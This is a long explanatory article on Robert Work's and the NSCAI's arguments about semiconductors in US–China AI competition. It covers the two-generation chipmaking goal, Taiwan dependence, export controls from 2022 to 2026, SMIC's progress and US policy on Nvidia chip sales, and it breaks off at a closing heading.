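# Robert Work on Semiconductors and the US–China AI Competition

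## Robert Work and the place of chips in AI competition, 2014 to 2021

Robert O. Work is a retired US Marine Corps colonel who served as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-highest post, from May 2014 to July 2017. He later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In that role he argued that the United States led China in AI partly because it was ahead in hardware, the chips that AI systems run on, and that dependence on factories in Taiwan put this lead at risk. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission set the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

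Work came to the subject from military strategy. According to NDIA's *Robert Work*, a conference biography from a defense industry association, he spent 27 years on active duty, was Under Secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013, and then ran the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, until his appointment as Deputy Secretary. At the Pentagon he launched the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use new technology to preserve the US military edge over China and Russia, and Project Maven, which used machine learning to sort through drone video. He returned to CNAS after leaving government. He also had a tie to WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm founded by former Obama administration officials. WestExec (2021) collected his press quotations from that year, several of them about Taiwan and chips.

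Congress created the NSCAI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 and asked it how the country should advance AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired its 15 members. The commission could not spend money or write rules. It mainly advised Congress, although its final report also went to the President. The House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), the record of a hearing in September 2020, shows that the commission sent recommendations every quarter and that the House put 11 provisions drawn from the first batch into its version of the next defense bill. Work was therefore speaking as an advocate for a legislative package, and some of his more alarming remarks need to be read with that in mind.

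### How an advanced chip comes about

Chips are made in stages, and different countries lead different stages. Engineers first design the circuit, using specialized software to lay out billions of transistors (tiny switches). A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit on a disc of silicon, using machines that print each layer of the pattern with light, etch it and deposit new material on top. Finally, other plants cut the disc into chips, test them, and package them with the connections they need to work in a computer. Many American design companies own no fab and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC.

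The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) puts US companies among the leaders in circuit design, design software and chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies are also indispensable in equipment. Taiwanese and South Korean companies lead in high-volume, leading-edge fabrication, and many US companies have moved their packaging and testing overseas. The US share of world chip manufacturing by sales fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. That figure covers both old and new kinds of chips, so it measures the general decline of US manufacturing better than the US position at the leading edge.

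A node, or generation, is a step in chip manufacturing technology. The National Academies define it by the smallest feature a fab can produce, in nanometers (billionths of a meter). That definition fits older nodes well, but the labels on recent ones, such as 7, 5 and 3, are trade names that no longer match any single dimension on the chip, and one company's 7 may be close to another's 10. Within one company's range, a smaller number still indicates more transistors in the same area and less electricity per calculation.

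Both matter for AI because training a model consists largely of simple arithmetic, repeated an enormous number of times across many chips at once. Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, explained at a CNAS press briefing with Work in March 2018 that neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so chip designers can drop the more exact operations and use the transistors for a larger number of less precise arithmetic units. Adding transistors then speeds up training quite directly. Older chips can do the same calculations, but the operator needs more of them and pays more for electricity.

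### The Pentagon's own chip supply

While Work was Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon had a problem with its chip supply. It needs some custom chips that no adversary has had a chance to tamper with, and in 2004 it contracted with IBM to make them in secure US plants. By August 2014 it had accredited 64 trusted suppliers, but only IBM offered leading-edge technology that met the department's needs, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency. In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a company with US headquarters and an owner in Abu Dhabi, and the transfer closed in July 2015.

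Officials had few good options. At an October 2015 House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015), a Pentagon official put the cost of losing the IBM plants at more than $1 billion. The official added that the department accounted for less than 1 percent of the chip market, far too little to influence what manufacturers built. GAO's witness blamed the Pentagon's strategy, which had concentrated on preventing malicious circuits and protecting secrets. It had neglected the simpler danger of relying on one supplier, although an advisory panel had called for urgent action a decade earlier.

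The Pentagon kept the plants in its program under the new owner, but they fell behind. Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the government's one trusted fab could not make chips on a process finer than 32 nanometers. Commercial foundries were already shipping 10-nanometer chips.

Work's personal part in this is hard to see. The Pentagon's witnesses at the 2015 hearing were lower-ranking officials responsible for industry and engineering. The Department of Defense's *Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) Charter* (2015), dated that February, set up a network of in-house experts to check the security of software and hardware, and slides from the Joint Federated Assurance Center (2022) list it as a memo from the Deputy Secretary, the post Work then held. But Congress had already ordered the department to create such a body, and the memo dealt with tampering, while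 Work's later warnings were about supply, so there is little basis for tracing his argument about Taiwan to it.

### What Work said about chips before 2021

Work said rather little about chips. In CNAS's *Transcript* (2018) of the March briefing, which launched a task force on AI with Work as co-chair, he listed "advanced computing" among the technologies that make up AI. His examples were quantum computing and neural networks, and he did not mention chips or factories. He also doubted that the United States could ever build a two-decade lead, because "all of this technology is readily available to everyone," a remark that is hard to reconcile with a lasting hardware advantage.

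By January 2020 Work was giving computing power more attention. In CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020), he cited Stanford University's annual AI Index as showing that the computing behind leading AI results had doubled about every two years before 2012, in line with the pace of chip improvement, and every 3.4 months since. He also passed on a warning from business leaders and researchers that the United States could not easily unwind its ties with China in hardware, supply chains and investment without great economic cost. He said the commissioners were still in "a heated debate" about how far to separate the two countries' AI research.

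At the House hearing in September 2020, Work listed microelectronics among five areas for legislation and called the commission's recommendations on it "extraordinarily consequential." But he ranked workforce first and a national computing resource for researchers second, with microelectronics and cooperation with allies close behind. Schmidt explained more clearly why chips mattered. He said the commissioners had asked which technologies the country could realistically keep from a rival, and had concluded that algorithms and software would be hard to protect because competitors would rediscover or reproduce them. Parts of the hardware supply chain, however, were so specialized that they deserved "very special attention."

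The theme appears in Work's public record mainly through the commission, so it is hard to separate his own thinking from a position that 15 people worked out together. Schmidt has at least as good a claim to the central idea.

### The six-part AI stack

Work gave the fullest version of his comparison at a Pentagon press briefing on April 9, 2021. He had said in his opening remarks that China was slightly ahead in deploying AI applications at scale, and a reporter took this to mean that China was "way ahead" in general. Work corrected the reporter, explaining that the commission treated AI as a bundle of technologies, which it called the AI stack, and had asked who led in each of six elements (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

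| Element | Ahead in 2021 | Work's explanation or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | United States | It attracts the best people from around the world, but poor immigration policy could end that |
| Hardware | United States | The lead belongs to "the West more broadly," and a Chinese seizure of Taiwan could reverse it |
| Algorithms | United States | China could catch up within five to ten years |
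| Data | China | It has a great deal of data and fewer privacy restrictions |
| Applications | China | Its companies and government are very good at putting AI to use |
| Integration | China | It has a coherent national strategy for combining the other elements |

Work judged the United States to be ahead overall, even though each country led in three elements, because he considered talent, hardware and algorithms "so central and important to the stack." Later in the same briefing he called it "a really, really tight competition" and said the country should behave like a politician who runs as if losing. In 2018 he had similarly said that he would never approach any competition by claiming to be ahead. Given that habit, and the fact that he was promoting a report, his concession that the United States was ahead probably deserves more trust than his alarm.

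### Does a lead in hardware give a lead in AI?

Work's argument can be put in three steps:

1. The United States leads in talent, hardware and algorithms, and China leads in data, applications and integration.
2. Talent, hardware and algorithms matter more than the other three.
3. Therefore the United States is ahead in AI.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which Work asserted in half a sentence. He gave no measure of any element's importance, and people who shared a stage with him disagreed about how much each one mattered. Husain said in 2018 that better algorithms and better computing had helped the recent revival of neural networks, but that it came "mainly" from more data, which would favor China. Lynne Parker, then the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, told the 2020 CNAS event that new methods might one day need far less data and eliminate China's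 advantage almost overnight. Later events have supported Work's ranking more than Husain's, though not for the reason Parker gave. The language models that came to dominate the field need vast amounts of data, but much of it is text from the public internet, which China's millions of surveillance cameras do little to collect.

Applications and integration are a harder problem for Work. Countries want talent, chips and algorithms for the applications they make possible, so a country that leads in these inputs but trails in using them has only a potential advantage. For example, American companies were designing the world's best AI chips while the Pentagon's own trusted fab was stuck at 32 nanometers. As late as 2024, the National Academies found that Pentagon policy prevented it from using most of the advanced chips that military AI requires, because foreign companies made them abroad. Work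 knew the general problem well. He complained in January 2020 that the department's movement on AI over five years had been "modest," and better chips would have done little to change that.

Making the best chips also doesn't guarantee more computing power than a rival, since the rival may be able to buy them. When Work spoke in April 2021, most Chinese companies could still buy leading American AI chips, and the US government did not impose broad restrictions until October 2022. A lead in hardware becomes a lead in AI only if the leader keeps the chips, or the means of making them, from its rival. Schmidt included this condition in his testimony, but Work left it out of his argument at the briefing.

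A rival that cannot buy the best chips can use a larger number of worse ones. If each generation roughly doubles the computing a chip can do, a country two generations behind needs about four times as many chips, and considerably more electricity, to train the same model. That is a serious handicap, but at the growth rate Work cited in 2020, the computing used in the largest training runs was quadrupling about every seven months. Chips were improving far more slowly, so most of that increase came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. The number of chips a country can make or buy may therefore matter as much as how advanced they are, and a goal measured only in generations does not account for that number.

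Much of the argument still stands. Chips are harder to copy than algorithms, training depends on them, and in 2021 China could not make the best ones. But Work expected the American lead in algorithms to fade within a decade and thought bad immigration policy could lose the country its lead in talent. That leaves hardware as the most durable of the three American advantages, yet the United States did not manufacture the most advanced AI chips domestically.

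## The 2021 recommendation to stay two generations ahead of China

The commission approved its final report at a public meeting on March 1, 2021, as The Debrief reported, and four of its members presented it to two House subcommittees eleven days later. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) asked the country to keep a lead of "at least two generations" over China in the most advanced chips and to pay to maintain "multiple sources" of cutting-edge fabrication inside the United States. Both requests appear in one sentence, under a heading about building a resilient domestic base, so they are easy to read as a single goal.

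The United States could stay ahead of China in chipmaking technology without producing advanced chips at home, as it did in early 2021. American companies were designing chips that TSMC made in Taiwan on processes no Chinese foundry could match, while the four commissioners told Congress that the country was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for cutting-edge production. Conversely, if Intel, TSMC and Samsung all ran their newest processes in American plants and a Chinese company reached the same node a year later, the United States would have a secure supply but almost no lead.

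The two goals also respond to different dangers. A lead matters because China might otherwise use better chips to train better AI models or build better weapons. Domestic plants matter because a war, a blockade or an earthquake could stop shipments from Asia, and they would matter just as much if China had no chip industry. The government can extend the lead by funding research or by denying China the machines it needs, but neither policy adds plants at home. Paying a foreign company to copy an existing Asian plant in the United States makes the supply safer but does not improve on the world's best process.

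Domestic fabrication protects the US lead against one risk, the loss of Taiwan to China. If that happened, leading-edge plants in the United States would keep the country from falling behind. They would not protect the lead against a Chinese company that gets better at making chips. For that, the commission looked mainly to export controls, which the testimony lists under a different heading and the final report covers in a different chapter.

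### What the commission asked the government to pay for

In Chapter 13 of its final report, the commission began its case on chips by warning that about 90 percent of high-volume, leading-edge production would soon come from East Asia. For AI, this is a more relevant measure than the 12 percent US share of all chip manufacturing.

The commission asked the executive branch to produce a national microelectronics strategy within 270 days. Its most expensive recommendation was probably a 40 percent refundable tax credit for companies that build chip plants in the United States. With a refundable credit, the Treasury pays out whatever part exceeds the company's tax bill, which matters to a company that is spending heavily on a new plant and has little profit to tax. The commission justified the credit by noting that existing US incentives cut the cost of a plant by 10 to 15 percent, while rival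 countries' incentives cut it by 25 to 30 percent.

For a $30 billion plant, those percentages come to $3 billion to $4.5 billion in the United States and $7.5 billion to $9 billion elsewhere. A company that chose the United States would give up $3 billion to $6 billion in subsidies. If the whole cost qualified, a 40 percent credit would be worth $12 billion, more than the rival countries were offering. In practice it might be worth much less, since a credit for buildings and machines does not cover wages or electricity over the life of the plant.

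The commission also wanted roughly $12 billion for chip research over five years. The full credit on a single $30 billion plant would equal that five-year total, and the commission wanted several sources of supply. So if companies had responded as it hoped, most of the money would have gone to plants, although research is more likely to advance the leading edge. Neither the credit nor the research funding would directly slow China down.

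### Work's "110 miles"

Work made his most quoted remark about chips at the unveiling of the report in March. He said that the United States had a two-generation lead in advanced hardware but was "110 miles away from going two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind," according to a press quotation collected by WestExec. Taiwan is roughly that far from the Chinese mainland. *US Faces AI Leadership Crisis Due to High Taiwan Dependence in Semiconductors*, Kwon's news report on the event, says Work also called for swift action to preserve the lead. Work repeated the 110-mile remark at the Pentagon in April, but gave the distance as 100 miles and dropped the "maybe." According to the Rev transcript, he also explained more fully that the reversal would follow if China seized both Taiwan and the chip plants on it.

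A few weeks after the report came out, Work used the same number for a different claim in an interview with Federal News Network host Tom Temin. He said the United States was "about 110 miles from losing access" to the vast majority of cutting-edge chips if China invaded Taiwan. The country could lose access without falling behind China. An invasion that wrecked the plants, or a blockade that stopped shipments, would deprive the United States of chips but would not move China forward a generation. To pull ahead, China would have to capture the plants intact and keep them running with machines and parts that come largely from abroad. Work had just told Temin that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan led the world in the technology for making advanced chips.

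The claim about access is the more plausible of the two and the better argument for building plants at home. In the interview, Work described a domestic plant as a hedge against being cut off. He said that some plants cost up to $30 billion or $40 billion, so private companies were unlikely to build one without government help. His figure was high for 2021 but not far-fetched. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, puts the cost of the newest plants, which make 3- or 2-nanometer chips, at over $30 billion. A plant for the 5-nanometer chips of 2021 would probably have cost less.

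Work spoke to Temin about "a domestic fabrication facility," in the singular, which is less than the commission had asked for. One leading-edge plant would have put the whole country in roughly the Pentagon's 2014 position with IBM, relying on a single supplier that might sell its business or fall behind.

Schmidt, rather than Work, presented the commission's case on chips at the March 12 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Schmidt said the country depended too heavily on East Asia, especially Taiwan, and that most cutting-edge production took place in one plant 110 miles from China. He then gave the objective of staying two generations ahead and added, "It could not be clearer, in our view." Work spoke next, about how the armed forces should adopt AI. The chairman later asked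 which recommendations for the Pentagon mattered most among those Congress had not yet acted on. Work named a steering committee, a shared digital infrastructure and AI teams at the military's regional commands. He did not mention chips during the two-and-a-half-hour hearing.

Work's remark about the 110 miles reflected the commission's assessment, and other commissioners used the same language. Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist who also testified that day, called US military and intelligence systems "completely dependent" on chips made mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*, which also mentions the two-generation lead.

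Work discussed chips in the written answers printed at the end of the hearing record. When Representative Seth Moulton asked how the Pentagon could protect its technology while cooperating more closely with allies, Work replied that export controls on emerging technologies should focus on "discrete chokepoints" that the United States and its allies control, citing EUV and immersion lithography equipment as a clear example. Immersion machines shine light through a thin layer of water to sharpen the image, while EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength and can print even finer patterns. The answer closely follows the commission's report, but it addresses China's rate of progress, which Work left out of his public remarks about Taiwan and domestic plants.

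### Counting the generations

The testimony does not define a generation or explain whose factories count toward the lead. The best clue is footnote 6 of Chapter 13, where the commission put TSMC and Samsung at 5 nanometers and China at 12, and did not expect Intel to reach 7 before 2022. The count that follows is a reconstruction from those positions, not the commission's own calculation.

The number of generations between 12 and 5 nanometers depends partly on which process labels count as generations. TSMC labeled its successive processes 16, 12, 10, 7 and 5. The 12-nanometer process was a refinement of the 16, so the two count as one generation. The 10-nanometer process is harder to classify because TSMC moved on from it quickly and people in the industry often omit it when they list the major steps. The gap from 12 to 5 is three generations if the 10 counts and two if it doesn't, which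 matches the commission's figure.

Intel further complicates the comparison. In early 2021, its most advanced process in volume production was labelled 10 nanometers. Going by that label, Intel was one generation ahead of China if 10 nanometers counts as a generation, and level with China if it does not. However, the process fitted about as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's 7-nanometer process, so it could reasonably be classed as a 7-nanometer process.

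| Best plant compared with China's | Counting 10 nm | Leaving out 10 nm | Leaving out 10 nm and ranking Intel's 10 as a 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and partners, including Taiwan | 3 ahead | 2 ahead | 2 ahead |
| United States and partners, without Taiwan | 3 ahead | 2 ahead | 2 ahead |
| US companies only | 1 ahead | Level | 1 ahead |
| United States and partners, if China ran TSMC's plants | Level | Level | Level |
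| US companies only, if China ran TSMC's plants | 2 behind | 2 behind | 1 behind |

Removing Taiwan from the count makes no difference by itself, because Samsung was also making 5-nanometer chips in South Korea. Schmidt's statement about a single plant left out Samsung's production. Work's reversal, from two generations ahead to two behind, appears only in the middle column, and it requires that China capture TSMC's plants in working order and that Samsung be excluded from the comparison.

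Work's numbers can be reproduced, but they compare a two-generation lead held by the United States, Taiwan and South Korea together before the invasion with a two-generation deficit for American companies alone after it. Work credited the hardware lead to the West as a whole. If South Korea is counted in that group both before and after the invasion, the worst result in the table is a tie.

The case for leaving Samsung out rests on the quantity and safety of supply, which a count of generations does not measure. Samsung could not quickly have replaced everything TSMC made, and a war over Taiwan might well have disrupted South Korean shipments too. Louie described South Korea as a place the United States depended on.

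The commission also did not specify whether ownership or location makes a factory American when measuring the two-generation lead over China. Its goal of domestic fabrication requires plants to be in the United States, so a TSMC plant there would qualify. If foreign-owned plants in the United States also count toward the lead, the country's position depends partly on which process a Taiwanese or South Korean company decides to install in them.

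A company can also rename a process without changing how it makes the chips. In July 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10-nanometer process "Intel 7." The new name arguably gave a fairer idea of how the process compared with TSMC's, but anyone counting generations by label would have credited the United States with an extra one because of what was largely a marketing decision.

Measuring China's lag also requires deciding when a country has reached a node. The Hoover Institution found that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips (the kind that do calculations) below 10 nanometers at commercial scale. As of 2022, SMIC, China's leading foundry, had generally not sold such chips, except one for mining cryptocurrency. Mining chips repeat a simple circuit many times and are easier to make than a large AI processor. If that one product was enough to put China at 7 nanometers,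 China would be only one generation behind the 5-nanometer plants in the commission's footnote on either path. A test based on volume production would exclude it. The commission's goal needed a test of this kind, because a company can make a few chips on a new process long before it can make them reliably and cheaply.

A gap of about two generations already existed before 2021. ITIF quotes G. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of the research firm TechInsights, as saying in 2024 that Chinese companies were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. If he is right, the commission was asking the country to preserve a lead it had already held for years, which makes the goal look achievable. It also makes success hard to attribute, because a two-generation lead in later years might have little to do with the commission's program.

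### Smaller gains from each generation

The commission recognized that a two-generation lead is worth less when each new generation brings a smaller improvement. If each generation doubles what chips can do, a two-generation lead is a fourfold advantage. If each generation improves chips by 40 percent, the advantage is slightly less than twofold. At 20 percent, it is only 44 percent, so the United States could meet the goal and still lose most of the benefit.

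SCSP, a think tank that Schmidt founded as a successor to the commission, made the same point in 2023. Its *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* warned that the country could no longer count on exponential gains in computing. Moore's Law, which SCSP described as the prediction that available computing power would double every two years, was breaking down as the industry approached physical limits.

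New generations may also take longer to arrive. ITIF put SMIC about five years behind TSMC and its peers in leading-edge logic chips. If Hutcheson's two generations describe the same gap, each generation was taking about two and a half years. A slower pace gives a follower more time to catch up before the next generation arrives. It also means the leader is spending $30 billion or more on a plant whose advantage over the previous one is shrinking.

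The commission recommended funding other ways of improving chips. These included new materials that might do some jobs better than silicon, new devices to improve on or replace the conventional transistor, and advanced packaging, which connects several chips so closely that they work almost as one. This is a sensible response to smaller gains, and it explains why the commission wanted research money as well as subsidies for plants.

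A goal expressed in generations does not account for better packaging, though, which can make a processor more powerful without moving it to a new node. China could also use packaging to get more out of its older chips, so the technique could help it get around a two-generation lead as well as help the United States extend one. A goal based on what finished chips can do, such as calculations per dollar or per unit of electricity, would have included these improvements on both sides. It would also have made it possible to tell whether a two-generation lead was still worth having.

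## Export controls and China's chipmaking, 2021 to 2026

The commission wanted to slow China's progress in chipmaking by limiting the machines China could buy. In the joint testimony of March 2021, Schmidt and colleagues asked for controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* for Chapter 14 of the final report urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse, by default, export licenses for EUV and argon fluoride immersion lithography machines bound for China.

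The blueprint does not name a node at which to hold China. It says immersion machines can make chips at 16 nanometers and below, and a footnote adds that only immersion and EUV machines can mass-produce chips even at 28. A complete ban would therefore have kept China from equipping new plants to mass-produce chips at 28 nanometers or below. But Chinese plants already had immersion machines, and the commission expected only to "degrade" their production by making repairs harder. Its draft executive order said that controls should slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks." NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, the summary of the chapter, says that controls should hold back rivals' domestic industries as well as deny them sensitive equipment.

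The commission preferred controls on machines to controls on finished chips because sweeping limits on general-purpose chips would hurt American chip companies, and because none of the largest toolmakers was Chinese. Machines are also harder to smuggle. AI chips fit in a suitcase, while an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. Withholding one machine also denies a rival every chip it would have made. However, controls on machines take longer to work, because a rival can keep using the ones it already has.

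The commission thought such controls would have a "relatively minimal cost." That was optimistic, since by its own figure China accounted for 29 percent of world imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018. It proposed much lighter controls on finished AI chips. American sellers would have to certify that buyers would not use high-end chips for human rights abuses, and file quarterly reports on their sales to China.

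### From two generations to the largest possible lead

The Biden administration soon adopted a more ambitious goal. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech given that September, Sullivan said the government had previously used a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible." Although the two goals lead to different rules, the speech did not strictly contradict the commission's report, because Sullivan was describing old export control practice and the commission had asked for a lead of *at least* two generations.

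If officials let China buy whatever it needs to stay exactly two generations behind, the permitted node advances each time the leading edge does. With a fixed threshold, the gap grows as the leading edge advances. The table compares the two policies, using the threshold of 16 or 14 nanometers that the US government set in October 2022 and counting the major steps as 28, 16, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometers.

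| Leading edge | Best node allowed by a two-generation rule | Best node allowed by the fixed line | Gap under the fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 16 nm | 28 nm | 3 generations |
| 3 nm | 7 nm | 28 nm | 4 generations |
| 2 nm | 5 nm | 28 nm | 5 generations |

TSMC started volume production at 2 nanometers in late 2025, so a two-generation rule would now let China make 5-nanometer chips. According to the blueprint's footnote, only EUV machines can mass-produce those chips. The commission asked for an EUV ban with no expiry date, which would eventually be stricter than its goal required.

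Sullivan was speaking at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the commission's successor, and Work was on its Board of Advisors. Four days earlier, Work and Schmidt had discussed SCSP's new report with journalists. Work's public record after 2021 is thin, and the transcript of that discussion, the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022), contains the closest thing in it to a statement on chips. Work said that if the United States lost the technology competition, China would control "the production of critical tech." He said the United States did not necessarily have to control that production to win, "but we want to be able to compete in that area." He also supported an alliance of democracies to build secure networks and other digital infrastructure, which he called "more of an aspirational goal."

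Work spent most of the hour on autonomous weapons, and the remarks about chips that day came from others. Schmidt warned against assuming that the CHIPS Act, the new law subsidizing American chip plants, was enough. Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's chief executive, named chips as one of three "battlegrounds," with AI and 5G. These remarks give no reason to credit Work with the export controls that followed a few weeks later.

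### The controls of 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for US equipment going to Chinese plants that made any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those nodes
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or below
- flash storage chips with 128 or more layers

*High Technology Competition*, a chapter of an online book, explains that the rules also restricted the help Americans could give such plants and covered some foreign products made with US technology.

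A separate threshold applied to AI chips. Officials multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a license if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its connection speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the processing speed the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

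The Commerce Department judged that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS)). In October 2023 the department dropped the connection-speed condition and added a test of computing power per unit of chip area. In December 2024 it added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers and limited sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

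The commission had said that controls must be coordinated with allies who could supply the same technology. The Biden administration instead imposed controls first and negotiated with allies afterwards. CNAS (2023), the think tank Work once ran, pointed out in June 2023 that the unilateral controls needed other countries' commitment to succeed. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for immersion machines with an overlay error (the misalignment between one printed pattern and another) of 1.5 nanometers or less. By October, CNAS saw much stronger alignment with partners than a year before.

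The Dutch threshold left out some older immersion machines that could still make advanced chips. In October 2023, the United States extended its own controls to machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometers, but only when they were going to advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government took over licensing the older models in 2024. These controls were narrower than the commission's recommendation to refuse immersion machines to all of China.

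### How China reached 7 nanometers

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main chip SMIC had made on a 7-nanometer-class process. SMIC had no EUV machines, but a plant can print finer details with an immersion machine by splitting a layer into several patterns and printing them one after another, each aligned with the last. This takes longer and creates more chances for error, which makes accurate alignment, or overlay, especially important. TSMC had made its own first 7-nanometer chips without EUV in 2018, so a ban on EUV alone was unlikely to stop China at 12 or 14 nanometers.

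Most of the later criticism concerns the immersion machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025) found that country-wide controls blocked only the most advanced tools and that most of the immersion systems sold in 2024 by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, went to China. Chinese companies also hid who the real buyers were. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that SMIC and Huawei were still acquiring older immersion machines and adapting them to make advanced chips. It proposes a country-wide presumption of denial and limits on servicing machines already in China, which is close to what the commission asked for in 2021.

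*Export Control Loopholes*, the Foundation for American Innovation's congressional testimony from November 2025, explains that the same immersion lithography machine can make ordinary 28-nanometer chips or nearly cutting-edge ones. This gave governments a reason to hesitate, because a rule based on the buyer's stated purpose is easy to evade, but a ban on the machine also blocks a lot of ordinary trade.

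### The gap in 2026

SMIC has improved its process since 2023. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's N+3 process. The process fits in more transistors than its predecessors, but Lee still places it in the 7-nanometer class and reports that it trails foreign rivals significantly in energy efficiency.

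China's 7-nanometer process is three generations behind the 2-nanometer leading edge. In 2021 China was two or three generations behind, depending on whether the 10-nanometer step counts, so the gap has stayed the same or grown by one generation. If N+3 were generously classed as a 5-nanometer process, the gap would be two generations. Either gap meets the commission's target, but any controls the commission inspired account for only part of that result. CNAS (2025) traces the denial of EUV to a 2019 agreement between the first Trump administration and the Dutch government, two years before the commission's final report.

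SMIC also appears to be using its advanced process for volume production, which its cryptocurrency chip could not show. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. Some of those products may not contain SMIC's best chips, but the total is far too large for a laboratory demonstration.

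AI processors are harder to make than phone chips because they are much bigger. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without one is roughly e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.3 defects per square centimeter, about 74 percent of one-square-centimeter phone chips would have no defects, compared with only 17 percent of six-square-centimeter AI processors. Designers can save some faulty processors by switching off the damaged parts. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei's yield on AI chips had reached almost 40 percent, double the figure a year earlier. Still, the American Enterprise Institute put Huawei's output in mid-2026 at only a fraction of what the US-led industry makes.

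SMIC's finances look better than its position in leading-edge chips. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible. But SMIC attributed its unexpectedly strong quarter to controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, which typically manage power. These products support AI systems but do not perform the main calculations or require the newest node.

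Huawei is also trying to get more performance from the process nodes it already has. Its Kirin 9050 Pro, released in September 2026, stacks logic circuits in layers inside one chip. Huawei reports a 42 percent gain in phone performance (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). The design shortens the distance signals travel, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*. Huawei also says the chip contains no US-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*), but such a chip can still be made on American and Dutch machines.

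To go much further, China probably needs its own EUV machines. A July 2025 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found little progress in Chinese lithography over five years, as Fang (2025) reports in *China Faces ‘Critical Chokepoint’ in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*. Five months later, Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The two findings are compatible because a prototype doesn't show up in market shares. ASML took many years to turn its first prototypes into machines that chipmakers could use in volume production.

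### Selling American AI chips to China

While the controls on chipmaking machines mostly tightened, policy on finished chips reversed. After the October 2023 rules, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which scored about 2,370 on the US government's measure of chip performance. The second Trump administration imposed a license requirement on it in April 2025, said in July that it would allow sales, and in August arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from them. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying it.

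In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times as much as the H20 and more than three times the old limit of 4,800. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory bandwidth. Its rule also capped the volume shipped to China at half of a product's US sales.

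This closely resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales by saying that China was not getting even America's third-best chips. The H200 is a 5-nanometer-class product, two generations behind the 2-nanometer leading edge. The commission had also been willing to allow sales of advanced chips to China under conditions, but it wanted much tighter limits on chipmaking machines than governments later adopted.

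### The objection that controls speed up China

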